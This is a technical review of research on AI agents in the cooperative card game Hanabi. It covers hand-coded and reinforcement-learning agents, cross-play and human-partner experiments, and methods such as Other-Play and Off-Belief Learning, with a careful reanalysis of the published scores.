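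In HOAD, the imitations of IGGI and Outer average 1.0 or 1.8 points together, depending on who moves first. *Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners* (2020) reports an average of 15.25 for hand-coded versions of the same two agents. IGGI and Outer can therefore cooperate rather well, and the low HOAD scores don't reflect the rules these agents follow.

The choice of agents also biased the results. Sarmasi and colleagues wanted HOAD to be a varied collection, so they looked for agents that scored much lower with each other than with copies of themselves. HOAD is useful for testing whether a program can adapt to diverse partners, but we can't infer from its low cross-play scores how common such failures are among Hanabi agents.

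### Networks trained with and without hand-coded partners

One of the eight agents in HOAD was trained with Rainbow DQN, a reinforcement learning method in which a neural network learns to estimate how much each possible action will eventually add to the score. Separate runs of Rainbow arrive at nearly the same strategy, unlike those of the actor-critic agent that Bard and colleagues also tested. *Generating and Adapting to Diverse Ad-Hoc Cooperation Agents in Hanabi* (2020) reports that the actor-critic agent scored over 20 points in self-play but close to zero when paired with separately trained copies of itself or with a Rainbow agent.

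*Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent* found that Rainbow's consistency does not extend to partners of another kind. Networks that had trained only with their own copies cooperated badly with simple hand-coded agents. The researchers then added the hand-coded agents to the training, one at a time or as a mix. The resulting networks did badly in self-play. The one trained with the whole mix averaged 10.38 points under strict scoring.

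The loss in self-play is understandable because a network trained only with Outer has never played with a partner like itself. It can do well with Outer by supplying plain facts, but nothing in that training teaches two such networks how to interpret each other's actions. For most agents, a self-play score measures how well they play with their most familiar partner, but for these networks it is closer to a cross-play score.

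In a companion study, *Behavioral Evaluation of Hanabi Rainbow DQN Agents and Rule-Based Agents*, Canaan, Gao and colleagues (2020) tested how well networks trained with one hand-coded partner play with others. The networks usually played well only with partners they had trained with, but the one trained with a particular hand-coded agent learned a much more general policy. Adding more training partners may therefore matter less than choosing one whose behaviour rewards a way of playing that works with many others.

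How general that policy is depends on who the unseen partners were. The hand-coded agents in the project's published code, *hanabi ad hoc learning*, come from the collection of Walton-Rivers and colleagues. Several agents in that collection, such as IGGI and Piers, share most of their rules. A network that learns to play with one of them is already partly prepared for the others, so its success with them is weak evidence of how well it would play with different partners, including people.

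Canaan and colleagues also studied how the agents communicated, using code that tracks how readily an agent gives hints, how much information it has about the cards it plays, and how many of its plays succeed or fail. These figures can distinguish pairs with the same score. One pair may reach 12 points by playing only cards it knows to be safe, while another gets there by risking cards it only partly knows and losing lives. If an agent plays cards it knows little about and is usually right, it is probably inferring more from its partner's choice of hints than their literal content.

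### A measure of cooperation

Wollstadt, Krüger and Wiebel-Herboth, in *Quantifying Cooperation Between Rule-Based Hanabi Agents Using Information Theory* (2023), went further and tried to measure cooperation itself. They looked at pairs of consecutive actions. A₀ is one player's action, A₁ is the partner's reply, and T is the result of the reply: a point, no point or an error. The information that the two actions jointly give about the result splits into four parts:

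I(A₀, A₁; T) = shared + unique to A₀ + unique to A₁ + synergy

The shared part is what either action would reveal alone, and each unique part is what only one of them reveals. Synergy is what an observer can learn only from both actions together. Suppose that plays succeed after a hint and fail after a discard. An observer who knows that the first player gave a hint and the second played a card can tell that the play succeeded. Knowing only about the played card isn't enough, because the first player may have discarded, and knowing only about the hint isn't enough, because the second player may have discarded. Wollstadt and colleagues treat synergy as a sign of cooperation and report it as a share of the total information.

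Five hand-coded agents (Internal, Outer, IGGI, Piers and Van den Bergh) played 1,000 simulated games per setting. Synergy rose with the average score, with a correlation of 0.90 when the agents played copies of themselves and 0.99 when Piers played the others. With only five agents, these correlations rest on very few data points. They also follow partly from how synergy is measured, because it reflects how the agents' actions help to predict whether the team scored.

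When the Van den Bergh agent played with the weaker Internal agent, synergy was higher for the results of Internal's actions than for the results of Van den Bergh's. Wollstadt and colleagues interpret this as the stronger agent helping the weaker one more than it is helped in return. The team score can't show this imbalance because both players receive the same score.

Synergy still doesn't fully measure understanding, because it records whether an action was a hint, a discard or a play but ignores which cards were involved. In the example position, two copies of Newest always follow a hint with a successful play, while Newest and Oldest, the invented agents with opposite conventions for two touched cards, always follow a hint with a misplay. In both cases the actions and the result never vary, so the actions carry no information about the result and synergy is zero. Real games vary more,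 but the measure can still miss the difference between a shared convention and a consistent misreading. Wollstadt and colleagues acknowledge that synergy adds little information beyond the score in Hanabi and expect it to be more useful where cooperation and success do not always go together. They left tests with people to future work.

### Why cross-play scores from different papers don't line up

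Siu and colleagues compiled a survey of agents' scores in two-player games and warned readers to be careful with direct comparisons, because the original studies differed in their partners, number of games and other conditions. Three of the survey's entries show how much those differences matter. The last column adds the partners used for each cross-play figure. Other-Play is a learned agent by Hu and colleagues.

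| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play | Partners in cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional | 12.6 | 13.8 | Outer and Full |
| Piers | 17.3 | 11.2 | Seven agents, including Piers itself and a random player |
| Other-Play | 24.1 | 22.5 | Other runs of the same training method |

Intentional's 13.8 is the average of its 13.0 with Outer and its 14.6 with Full, and one of those partners interprets hints exactly the way Intentional gives them. The 11.2 for Piers matches its average over games with two to five players, including games with Flawed and with a player who moves at random. The survey is about two-player games, where Piers scored 11.91. The table is therefore no reason to think that Intentional would be a better partner than Piers for a stranger. Other-Play's 22.5 also doesn't show that it would score 22.5, or even 13.8, with Outer.

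Figures can also change when one paper copies them from another. *Evolving Agents for the Hanabi 2018 CIG Competition* (2018) gives Piers a score of 11.8 with its seven partners, but the original table has 11.18. The 0.62 difference is larger than the gap between Piers and the fifth-placed agent in that table.

A common pool of partners would make the scores comparable, but the ranking would still depend on which partners were in it, as the results of Eger and colleagues show. The next table averages the same six scores over three possible pools, giving each partner equal weight and letting agents play with copies of themselves, as Walton-Rivers and colleagues did.

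| Partners in the pool | Outer | Intentional | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer and Intentional | **12.9** | 12.8 | 10.8 |
| Outer, Intentional and Full | 10.9 | **13.4** | 12.9 |
| Intentional and Full | 10.0 | 13.6 | **15.9** |

Each of the three agents comes first in one of the pools, and only Outer's lead is tiny. Full drops from first place to last when the pool contains Outer instead of Full, although none of the programs has changed. To predict from such an average how an agent will do with people, a researcher would have to know which mix of programs people resemble, and games between programs can't show that.

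## Experiments pairing people with hand-coded agents

Eger and colleagues followed their simulations with an experiment in which 224 people played with Outer, Intentional or Full. Intentional had the lowest self-play score of the three agents, yet people scored higher in their first game with it than with either of the others. The researchers also published records of many of the games, which can be used to study how the scores came about.

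### A random partner for each participant

Eger and colleagues recruited players through social media, the website BoardGameGeek and a board-game forum on Reddit. Participants were between 18 and 64 years old, and most played a lot. Of the participants, 152 called themselves gamers and 14 said they were not, while 148 chose the highest of four levels for how often they played board or card games. The researchers wanted to study people who already knew the rules, so they did not see this as a limitation. But the sample may have favoured Intentional, because experienced players are used to hints that mean "play this card", which is how Intentional uses most of its hints. Its advantage could be smaller among people who are new to such games.

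Participants played in a web browser. The program showed them what the agent had done on each turn and listed the hints each card had received, so they didn't have to remember them. It randomly assigned each participant one of the three agents without revealing which one or how it would behave. Outer played 79 of the first games, Intentional 73 and Full 72. Every first game used one of five preset decks to limit the effect of lucky and unlucky deals.

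After that game, participants answered questions about their experience with board games and Hanabi, and how recently they had played. They also rated how much they enjoyed playing with the agent, how good it was and how intentional its play seemed. They could then keep playing for as long as they liked without further surveys. Each new game used a newly shuffled deck and an agent again chosen at random. Participants played 1,211 games in total.

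The first games give the cleanest comparison because participants knew nothing about their partner and had not chosen it. Eger and colleagues compared the scores with an analysis of variance, which tests whether groups differ by more than chance would explain. The agent affected the score even after they controlled for age, experience, how recently people had played, and the deck (p < 0.0001). They then compared the agents in pairs, correcting for multiple comparisons. Intentional scored higher than Outer (p < 0.0001) and Full (p = 0.0295). Full also scored higher than Outer, but the difference was not significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.0715).

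The web page *Intentional AI for Hanabi* likewise reports that the new agent plays better than Osawa's with a person, although the two are comparable when the partner is another agent. The reversal is sharper for Full. A designer relying on self-play scores would have picked Full, at 17.1 points, and ranked Intentional last, at 12.6.

Of the three pools of partners compared earlier, the one with one copy of each agent gives the same order as the first games with people, with Intentional first, Full second and Outer third. This match is weak evidence that people resemble an even mix of these programs, because three agents can finish in only six orders and the three pools produced three different ones.

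### What teams with a person scored on average

Eger and colleagues show the distributions of scores with people and report tests on them, but they give no mean for any of the agents. Hu and colleagues cite an average of around 15.0 points from the 2017 study, for a hand-coded agent designed to play well with people, and mention it alongside their own results. They do not explain where the figure comes from, and it could be an estimate from a graph. In the 2017 paper, 15 appears as a score involving people only as the lower end of the 15 to 20 points that Eger and colleagues expected, from their own experience, two people to score in their first game together.

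The public records allow a rough check. Of the original 224 participants, 190 agreed to have their games and answers published, and the collection grew after the paper was written. Fukushima and colleagues analysed 2,040 games from 228 participants, so at least 38 were not among the 190. The next table shows their results for each agent, excluding five games in which the person never played a card.

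| Partner | Games | Ended on a third misplay | Mean score of the other games | Strict mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional | 646 | 26.2% | 16.4 | 12.1 |
| Full | 682 | 61.3% | 18.5 | 7.2 |
| Outer | 707 | 82.0% | 15.9 | 2.9 |

Let s be the share of games that end on a third misplay, c the mean score of the other games, and m the mean number of cards on the stacks when a third misplay ends a game. The two scoring rules then give:

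strict mean = (1 − s) × c

partial mean = (1 − s) × c + s × m

The partial mean over all 2,040 games is 12.1, so 15.0 is too high for the three agents together. Lost games ended at an average of 8.4 points (m). If that average was the same for every agent, the partial means would be about 14.3 with Intentional, 12.3 with Full and 9.8 with Outer. To raise the partial mean to 15.0, lost games would need to have ended at about 11 points with Intentional, 13 with Full or 15 with Outer. Intentional is therefore the most likely source of the figure, if the games in the 2017 study resembled those in the public collection. Even then, 15.0 would be a partial score for only the most successful of the three agents.

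### The same games under strict scoring

Strict scoring widens Intentional's lead. Fukushima and colleagues found that all three differences between the agents were significant, although their test treated every game as independent. Intentional scores higher than Full only because its games ended on a third misplay much less often. In games that did not end that way, teams with Full scored about two points more than teams with Intentional.

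This agrees with the first games in the 2017 experiment, where scores with Full peaked slightly higher than those with Intentional, but many participants with Full did much worse. Full would not necessarily score the 18.5 shown in the table if it lost fewer games, because the games it did not lose may have had easier decks or better players than those it lost.

Although Outer itself plays only safe cards, more than four in five of its games with people ended on a third misplay.

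Under strict scoring, teams with a person also scored 3.5 points lower than the simulated teams of Fukushima and colleagues, but this gap disappeared under partial scoring. The comparison depends heavily on Flawed, the deliberately bad agent, which played in 1,300 of the 4,900 simulated games, including every one that ended on a third misplay.

The published figures imply that the 3,600 games without Flawed averaged about 14.5 points under either rule. Teams with a person averaged about 7 points less than that under strict scoring and more than 2 points less under partial scoring. Teams with a person match the simulated average only when about a quarter of the simulated games include Flawed.

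Pairs of people scored higher than both groups. Fukushima and colleagues collected 425 games between people from the public website hanab.live, which averaged 18.5 points under strict scoring and 20.3 under partial scoring. About one game in five ended on a third misplay. The site's community publishes a system of conventions, and its players may have had much more practice together than the experiment's participants had with their agents. The 11-point difference under strict scoring therefore does not measure how many points a team loses when a program replaces a person. Measuring that would require a control group of human pairs playing through the same interface, which the 2017 experiment did not have.

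Applying strict scoring after the fact may understate how well people would have scored if they had played under it, because people who expect to keep their points have less reason to protect the last life than people who expect to lose everything. In the recorded games, the cards that people played with one life left had a 45.9% chance of failing, judged from the literal information, compared with 34.4% with all three lives left. Part of this increase may reflect which games got down to one life, since many of them would have been games with Outer. Still, these figures show no sign that people became more careful.

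The interface also let players discard while the team had all eight hint tokens, which Bauza's rules forbid. Fukushima and colleagues counted 1,375 such discards, in 460 of the 2,040 games. People made 549 of them, Intentional 422, Full 403 and Outer one. The agents differ because Outer gives a random hint when it has nothing useful to point out, while Intentional and Full discard. Under the published rules, Intentional would have had to give a hint it had just rejected as useless or dangerous, or risk playing a card. The interface therefore let it avoid some bad choices, but fewer than one per game, which is unlikely to account for the nine-point gap between Intentional and Outer.

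### Who lost the lives

Both players get the same team score, so it cannot show which of them made the mistakes. The records show who made them, and this differs from agent to agent. The next table uses Fukushima and colleagues' counts to show how many misplays each side made.

| Partner | Misplays by the person | Misplays by the agent | Lives lost per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional | 903 | 3 | 1.4 |
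| Full | 686 | 917 | 2.4 |
| Outer | 1,921 | 1 | 2.7 |

In the games with Outer, people made all but one of the misplays. This fits what Eger and colleagues expected when they designed Intentional, that people would mistake purely informative hints for invitations to play.

The experiment alone does not prove this explanation, because Intentional differs from Outer in two ways that could each raise a team's score. It chooses hints to prompt specific actions from its partner, and it discards more carefully. The records suggest that the hints are the main cause, since careful discarding protects cards the team still needs but does not stop a person from playing the wrong card. People took similar risks with both agents, playing cards with an average literal chance of failing of 38% with Intentional and 41% with Outer. But only 17.6% of their plays failed with Intentional, compared with 34.4%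 with Outer.

Full and Intentional make a cleaner comparison because they differ only in how they respond to hints. People followed both agents' hints about equally well. Their plays failed 14.4% of the time with Full and 17.6% with Intentional, and without the two most active participants this difference shrinks to 1.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero. Teams lost more lives with Full because of the agent's own misplays. It made 57% of the misplays in its games, while Intentional made almost none.

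Full plays as if its partner gives hints for the same reasons it does, but people often give them for other reasons. Suppose the red stack is at 1 and one of the two red 4s has been discarded. A person sees the other red 4 in Full's hand and tells Full that the card is red, hoping Full will keep it. Given that hint, the card could also be the red 2, so Full plays it. The team loses a life and can no longer build the red stack beyond 3. Only about half of the cards that people pointed out to Full were playable at the time.

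If hints are taken literally, the cards Full played had an average 32.3% chance of failing, but only 15.4% of them failed. Full evidently inferred more from people's hints than their literal content, which may be why its surviving games scored higher than Intentional's. But a Hanabi team can survive only two misplays, and an agent that fails on about one play in seven will often make that many by itself.

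The reversal between self-play and human partners comes from Full's assumptions about its partner. When Full plays with its copy, each agent gives exactly the kind of hint the other expects, so acting on an uncertain card usually works. People can also follow Full's hints, because it chooses them using a reasonable assumption about how people respond, but its assumption about how people give hints is less accurate. Intentional uses only the first assumption, so it scores fewer points than Full with its own copy but loses fewer lives with a person.

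In *Operationalizing Intentionality to Play Hanabi With Human Players*, Eger, Martens and colleagues (2021) describe two variants of their agents, report two experiments with people, and consider how an agent could use the timing of a person's moves as further information. Timing might help an agent interpret hints like the one about the red 4. A person who hesitates before naming a colour may be weighing several purposes, whereas an immediate hint is more likely to have an obvious one. The agent gets this evidence without using a hint token.

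### First games and later games

As participants played more games in the 2017 experiment, their scores with Full improved slightly and their scores with Outer fell. Over all 1,211 games, participants scored significantly higher with Full than with Outer (p < 0.0001), but the difference between Full and Intentional was no longer significant. Eger and colleagues suggest that people came to expect intentional behaviour, so Outer increasingly violated their expectations.

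The design of the experiment makes this plausible. Intentional and Full give the same kind of hint, so treating hints as invitations to play would have worked with about two in three randomly drawn partners. Nobody told participants when their partner changed, and a habit formed with one agent could easily carry over to the next. The public records also support this. People's plays with Full failed less often than the literal information predicted, by 19 percentage points in the games with preset decks and 25 points in the others. With Outer, the margin was 8 points in the preset games and 6 in the others.

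Other explanations are possible. Later games used random decks instead of the five preset ones, so they may have been easier or harder. They also came only from people who chose to continue. In the public records, 106 of the 228 participants played only one game, and people who had a frustrating first game may have been more likely to stop. To test Eger and colleagues' explanation, a researcher would have to track the same people across games and check whether their results with Outer got worse after they played with Intentional or Full.

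The larger problem is that very few people played most of the games. Two participants made 53% of the human plays in the public records and took part in 1,106 games, more than half the total. The median participant played two games. Fukushima and colleagues calculate that the data are equivalent to equal contributions from about seven people. The strict means of 12.1, 7.2 and 2.9 therefore largely describe how well two people played with these agents after hundreds of games.

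The same concern applies to the claim that Full caught up with Intentional. Eger and colleagues corrected their test for the number of comparisons, but they do not mention correcting for repeated games by the same person. A difference that is not statistically significant may also still exist. In the public records, most of which are from later games, Full scored nearly five points lower than Intentional under strict scoring, so if Full did catch up, it was only under partial scoring.

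Some results hold up well, however. Each agent appears in roughly a third of the games (Outer in 707, Full in 686 and Intentional in 647), which is consistent with a random draw. Without the two most active participants, the share of people's plays that failed was still 17 to 19 percentage points higher with Outer than with the other agents. Fukushima and colleagues also compared each participant's failure rates with different agents, giving each person equal weight. The rate averaged 22 points lower with Full than with Outer among the 69 people who had played with both, and 21 points lower with Intentional than with Outer among the 64 who had played with both. Between Full and Intentional, the same comparison showed a difference of less than one point.

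People therefore misplayed less with the two agents that choose hints by their purpose, and this result does not depend on a few enthusiasts. The evidence for ranking Intentional above Full comes mainly from the first games of 2017 and from the lives that Full itself lost.

### How people judged their partners

In a survey after the first game, participants who rated their agent's play as more intentional also tended to like playing with it more and to think it more skilled. Eger and colleagues measured these associations with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two sets of ratings put everyone in the same order and 0 if there is no association. Tau was 0.45 for liking and 0.52 for skill, both with p < 0.0001. Leaving ties aside, a tau of 0.45 means that if we pick two participants at random, the one who saw more intention also liked the agent more about 73% of the time.

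Eger and colleagues take this as further evidence that people prefer agents that act intentionally. The correlations support a narrower claim, because they concern how intentional an agent seemed. The paper gives no average rating of intentionality for each agent, so we cannot tell whether people saw more intention in Intentional than in Outer. People may have seen a purpose even in Outer's random hints. Eger and colleagues cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that people readily explain the behaviour of complex systems by attributing goals to them, and forgive some lapses in rationality.

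The score itself could also have produced the correlations, because participants learned it before they filled in the survey. They might have described the partner as likeable, skilled and purposeful because they had just scored 20 points, or denied all three because they had lost three lives in a few turns, without having noticed anything specific about its hints. A researcher could test this by comparing the ratings of people who got the same score.

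Eger and colleagues grouped participants by score range to compare enjoyment among people with similar scores. Among those who scored between 13 and 18 points, 10 of the 14 who played with Full rated their enjoyment at 3 or more out of 5, compared with 7 of the 33 who played with Intentional. The p-value for this difference was 0.0827 after correction for multiple comparisons. Of the 17 participants who scored more than 18 with Full, 15 rated their enjoyment at 3 or more. The researchers suggest that Intentional, the simpler agent, may be more frustrating when a team falls just short of a high score, but say they would need more data to be sure.

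Comparing people with equal scores also undoes some of the benefit of random assignment. Scores with Full varied widely, and up to 41 of its 72 participants scored below 13. Those who did better may have given hints in a way that happened to suit Full, and may have enjoyed the game for that reason. The result is still a reason not to treat the score as a measure of how people experience a partner. Intentional produced the best scores in first games, yet most people who did moderately well with it rated it low for enjoyment.

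In *Implicit Communication of Actionable Information in Human-AI Teams*, Liang, Proft and colleagues (2019) asked people whether they thought their teammate was human. Their main agent used implicature, Grice's term for what a speaker conveys without literally saying it. The baseline agent relied on entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Judging by these descriptions, the comparison resembles the one between an agent that hints at what its partner should do and one that tries to tell its partner as much as possible. Fukushima and colleagues report that the study collected 246 completed surveys. Of the participants who played with the implicature agent, 41% thought their teammate was human, compared with 24% of those who played with the baseline.

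This suggests that people can notice the difference between hints with an implied meaning and hints that only reduce uncertainty, which the 2017 correlations cannot show. But seeming human is different from being predictable. People may easily anticipate an agent that is obviously a machine and struggle to anticipate a person who is playing for the first time.

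## Agents trained without human games, and the first test with people

Eger and colleagues built ideas about human conversation into Intentional and Full, but an agent can learn to play without them. In self-play training, one neural network controls both players and learns only from the shared score, without human players or examples of human games. By 2019, networks trained this way scored far higher than Intentional or Full, at least when they played with copies of themselves.

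### Why separate runs end up with different codes

A network that learns to give and interpret hints at the same time has to try random actions now and then to discover better strategies, but an action that may be random gives the partner less information. Suppose a hint is the best choice only when the receiver holds one particular hand, which has a 2% chance of occurring. If the hinter always makes its best choice, the hint identifies the hand with certainty. If the hinter picks at random from 20 possible actions on one turn in ten, the same hint raises the probability of that hand only to 79%.

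*Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu and Foerster, 2019) proposed a way around this, known as SAD. On each turn during training, the acting player selects both the action it currently rates best and the action it will carry out, which is sometimes random. Only the second affects the game, but the partner receives both as input and can learn from the first. After training, the random choices stop, so the two actions are always the same and the partner needs no extra information. Over 13 training runs, SAD averaged 23.87 points in two-player games under strict scoring. The best network from these runs scored a perfect 25 in about half its games.

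Training of this kind rewards any code that both players share. Suppose early in a run the network happens to give the hint "blue" slightly more often when the partner's leftmost card is playable. Playing that card after "blue" then earns points slightly more often than before, which makes "blue" a better hint for it, and the two habits reinforce each other until they are fixed. In another run, the same meaning may by chance become attached to "green" or to a rank. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) uses the blue hint for the leftmost card as its example of a convention that helps in self-play and fails with unfamiliar partners.

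In their 2020 work on Other-Play, Hu and colleagues trained 12 SAD networks, using four designs with three random seeds (starting points for the random numbers) each, and had every pair play 10,000 games. The networks averaged 23.97 points with their own copies and 2.52 with one another, or 3.02 without the worst network. One network used a hint about a certain colour to get its partner to discard the first card, but the partner it scored worst with responded by playing the second card. Two copies of Outer, which infer nothing from each other's choices, average about 13 points, so agents with different private codes can score much lower than agents with no code.

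### Other-Play and the lever game

Hu and colleagues call the missing ability zero-shot coordination, which means playing well with an unfamiliar partner from the first game, without any earlier agreement. They imagine designers who can agree on a training method but not on the resulting strategies. Each designer trains an agent alone, and the agents then play a single game together. A method is good if the separately trained agents score well together.

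Their own method, Other-Play, starts from the symmetries of a game. A symmetry is a relabelling of the game's states, actions and observations that leaves the rewards and the probabilities of each outcome unchanged. Colours in Hanabi are symmetric because each has the same ten cards and the same kind of stack, so swapping red and blue everywhere doesn't change the game. There are 120 ways to relabel the five colours. Ranks are not symmetric, because stacks run upwards from 1 and the deck has three 1s of each colour but only one 5.

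Self-play looks for the agent A with the highest J(A,A). Other-Play replaces the exact copy with a relabelled one:

J_OP(A) = average over all symmetries φ of J(A, φ(A))

Here φ(A) is a copy of A that plays the same strategy under the relabelling φ. In practice, the training program shuffles the colour names separately for each player before every game. A card labelled red for one player's network may be labelled green for the other's. The code in which "blue" means the leftmost card no longer works, because the partner may receive the hint as any of the five colours.

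In a small game, two strangers each pull one of ten levers and receive the lever's reward only if they choose the same one. If every lever is worth 1, they can only guess, and their expected reward is 0.1. If one lever is instead worth 0.9, self-play still settles on a lever worth 1, since an agent always matches its copy. But the choice among those nine levers is arbitrary, so separately trained agents match one time in nine and receive about 0.11 on average.

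Under the Other-Play objective, each of the nine levers is also worth only 0.11, because the relabelled copy is equally likely to pull any of them. The lever with a reward of 0.9 is unique, so relabelling never moves it and it keeps its full value. Across 30 runs, Other-Play agents chose that lever both in training and with new partners. Self-play agents scored 1 in training but failed to coordinate with new partners.

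Hu and colleagues added colour shuffling to SAD. They also tested an auxiliary task from the 2019 work, in which the network predicts whether each of its own cards is playable, discardable or unknown. The table gives the means for 12 networks of each kind.

| Training | Self-play | Cross-play, same method |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with the auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
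| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Colour shuffling barely lowers self-play scores and adds nearly 13 points in cross-play. The auxiliary task alone adds slightly more, although its purpose was to improve self-play. Hu and colleagues suggest that it encourages networks to act on literal information and confident predictions, which makes them less likely to develop codes. The survey of agents' scores lists 22.5 for Other-Play, which is the result with both additions after removing the worst network.

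Colour shuffling removes only codes that treat one colour differently from another. The worst partner in the SAD and Other-Play group used hints of any colour to get the fifth card played. Shuffling also does not affect the invented agents Newest and Oldest, because their rules for choosing between two touched cards depend on position. Each scores 1 with a recoloured copy of itself, the highest possible J_OP in that example, but the two fail every time they play together.

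### What the proof takes for granted

Hu and colleagues offer a proof that if one designer uses Other-Play, their partner can do no better than to use it too, and that no other method would give the pair a higher average score. They argue that, without labels, a training method is as likely to produce any relabelled version of a strategy as the strategy itself. Two separately trained agents therefore earn J_OP on average, which is the quantity Other-Play maximises.

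The proof covers only partners built for zero-shot coordination with the same method, which excludes people. It also leaves out cues that people share. Two friends who lose each other in New York can often think of the same place to meet, although nothing in the abstract structure of the problem singles it out. In Hanabi, the newest card might stand out to people in the same way. An agent that scores well under the proof's assumptions could fail to use such cues and could misread a person who uses them.

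Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, found a gap in the proof even for partners of the intended kind, because it assumes that only one strategy has the highest J_OP. Their counterexample is a game with two levers and two rounds, in which the players gain 1 if they match and lose 1 if they do not. They can only guess in the first round, and then they see each other's choice. If they matched, they can match again by both repeating their choice or by both switching, and the two strategies are equally good. A pair that shares either strategy earns 0.5 on average. If one player repeats and the other switches, they fail to match in the second round whenever they matched in the first, and the pair loses 0.5 on average.

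Treutlein and colleagues repair the method by adding a fixed rule for choosing among tied strategies, and prove that the result is optimal for the problem as Hu and colleagues posed it. They are still dissatisfied, because designers would have to agree on an arbitrary rule in advance, and zero-shot coordination is supposed to work without such agreements. They propose that designers share only high-level ideas, and no code, settings or random seeds.

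A similar split occurs in Hanabi. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) report in *Off-Belief Learning* that Other-Play networks regularly settle on rank hints to tell a partner to play a card. The researchers obtained a network that relies on colour hints instead by giving an extra reward for them early in training. Ordinary Other-Play networks averaged 21.8 points with one another but 4.1 with the colour-hint network. Much of their success in cross-play therefore came from a shared preference for rank hints.

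### Twenty players from a board game club

The 2020 work also includes a small test with people, for which Hu and colleagues recruited 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with an Other-Play network and one with a self-play network, without being told anything about either. The order alternated between participants so that practice would not favour one agent.

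The Other-Play network had the highest cross-play score of the networks trained with both colour shuffling and the auxiliary task. The self-play network had the highest cross-play score in Hu and Foerster's public collection. It averaged 23.99 points with a copy of itself and 20.99 with networks that differed from it only in their random seed, so it was not one of the 12 SAD networks that averaged about 3 points with one another.

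Each of the 20 decks was played twice, once with each network and with a different person each time. The human-agent scores use partial scoring.

| | Other-Play network | Self-play network |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score with people | 15.75 | 9.15 |
| Standard error | 1.23 | 1.18 |
| Games that ended on a third misplay | 45% | 85% |
| Decks with the higher score | 15 | 3 |

The remaining two decks were ties. Hu and colleagues report p = 0.004 for the comparison by deck, from a one-sided test that leaves out the ties. Counting the ties against Other-Play raises the p-value to about 0.02. The standard errors give a range of about 3 to 10 points for the 6.6-point difference. Twenty games per agent are too few to measure the advantage precisely, but the results are hard to dismiss as luck.

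The self-play network scored 20.99 points with separately trained versions of itself but 9.15 with people, which is the more informative comparison for this network. It passed the easy first test that Hu and colleagues had proposed, then lost 17 of its 20 games with people. It trailed the Other-Play group by more than six points with people, but by only about one point in cross-play, where its test was easier because the Other-Play networks also differed from one another in design.

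The drop is probably larger than these figures suggest, because the cross-play scores in the 2020 work appear to use strict scoring. Only three of the self-play network's games with people avoided a third misplay, so under that rule it could not have averaged more than 3.75 points, even if all three had been perfect. The Other-Play network could not have averaged more than 13.75.

An experiment in the appendix of the 2020 paper suggests how similarly trained agents can play well together and still be hard for a person to follow. Hu and colleagues trained two separate groups of four networks, in which each network played with the others in its group. Networks from different groups averaged about 20 points together, although the two groups used colour hints in quite different ways and neither treated the colours as interchangeable. This difference had little effect on their scores because they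 seldom gave colour hints. A person who often gives colour hints would face the mismatch repeatedly. It is unclear whether this happened to the self-play network in the human test, because the reported results do not separate the person's misplays from the agent's.

Hu and colleagues had a more favourable impression when they played with Other-Play agents themselves. The agents tended to use a colour hint either to mark a card worth saving or to prepare for a rank hint that would settle which card was meant. Hu and colleagues reported that experienced players do not usually play this way, but that they found it easy to understand. In the terms borrowed from robotics, such hints would be legible even though a practised partner would not predict them.

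The test does not isolate the effect of colour shuffling. The two networks had different designs and came from different sets of training runs, and Hu and colleagues describe the self-play network only as the best available of its kind. A better control would have been a network from their own runs, trained with the auxiliary task but without the shuffling. Because games were paired by deck, differences between players still affect the results. However, each person played with both agents, so unusually good players could not have given one agent an advantage.

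The comparison with hand-coded agents is weaker still. Hu and colleagues compare their 15.75 with the average of about 15.0 they cite for a hand-coded agent playing with people. A standard error of 1.23 makes any true mean from about 13 to 18 plausible, so the two figures are statistically indistinguishable. They also come from different participants, decks and interfaces, and the 15.0, which most likely refers to Intentional, is uncertain too. About 26% of the recorded games with Intentional ended on a third misplay, compared with nine of 20 (45%) with Other-Play, but so few games are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about a quarter to two thirds. In 2020, a network trained without human games had perhaps caught up with a rule-based agent from 2017 that played poorly with a copy of itself.

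### Off-Belief Learning

Other-Play removes only one source of arbitrary codes, the names of the colours, while Off-Belief Learning, which Hu and colleagues published in 2021, removes the process by which codes of any kind form. In self-play, the meaning of an action depends on the strategy that produced it, and the best strategy depends on what actions mean. Many codes satisfy both conditions, and which one the agents learn is a matter of chance. Off-Belief Learning removes this circular dependence by fixing the meaning of past actions in advance.

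The method needs a starting strategy, π₀, and computes a new one, π₁. At each turn, the network estimates the value Q of an action on two assumptions: every action so far came from π₀, and every action from now on will come from π₁. The new strategy then favours the actions with higher values:

π₁(a) ∝ exp(Q(a) / T)

The number T controls how strongly the best action dominates, and actions of equal value get equal probability.

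At level 1, π₀ picks every action at random. A random hinter is equally likely to say "red" for any hand that makes the hint legal, so the hint carries only its literal information. But the level 1 agent does not assume that future play will be random, so it can give a hint because a partner who takes it literally will then play the right card. Level 1 therefore interprets hints much as Outer does, but it has learned which facts are worth a hint token.

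This is also why the method should produce the same strategy in every run. At the last turn of a game, π₀ determines what the player should believe about the hidden cards, which fixes the value of each action. Those values then fix the values at the turn before, and so on back to the start. Hu and colleagues prove that there is exactly one π₁ for any π₀ and any T above zero. Actions of equal value get equal probability, so ties cannot lead to different solutions of the kind that Treutlein and colleagues found.

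Level 2 repeats the procedure with level 1 as the new π₀. It interprets past actions as the choices of a level 1 player, who gives useful facts and avoids wasteful moves. If a partner passes up an action that looked good, a level 2 agent infers that the partner can probably see a reason against it. Levels 3 and 4 each interpret past actions in terms of the level below, but agents at every level expect future actions to come from their own level. Each level adds one step of reasoning and starts from a defined policy instead of an arbitrary result of training.

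The distinction between past and future matters because older methods treat the partner as less sophisticated throughout. For example, in k-level reasoning, the first level learns the best response to a partner who plays at random and will continue to do so. Such a partner soon loses all three lives, so there is little point in telling it anything. When the researchers tried this in 2020, the best of ten levels averaged only about 10 points when paired with a copy of itself.

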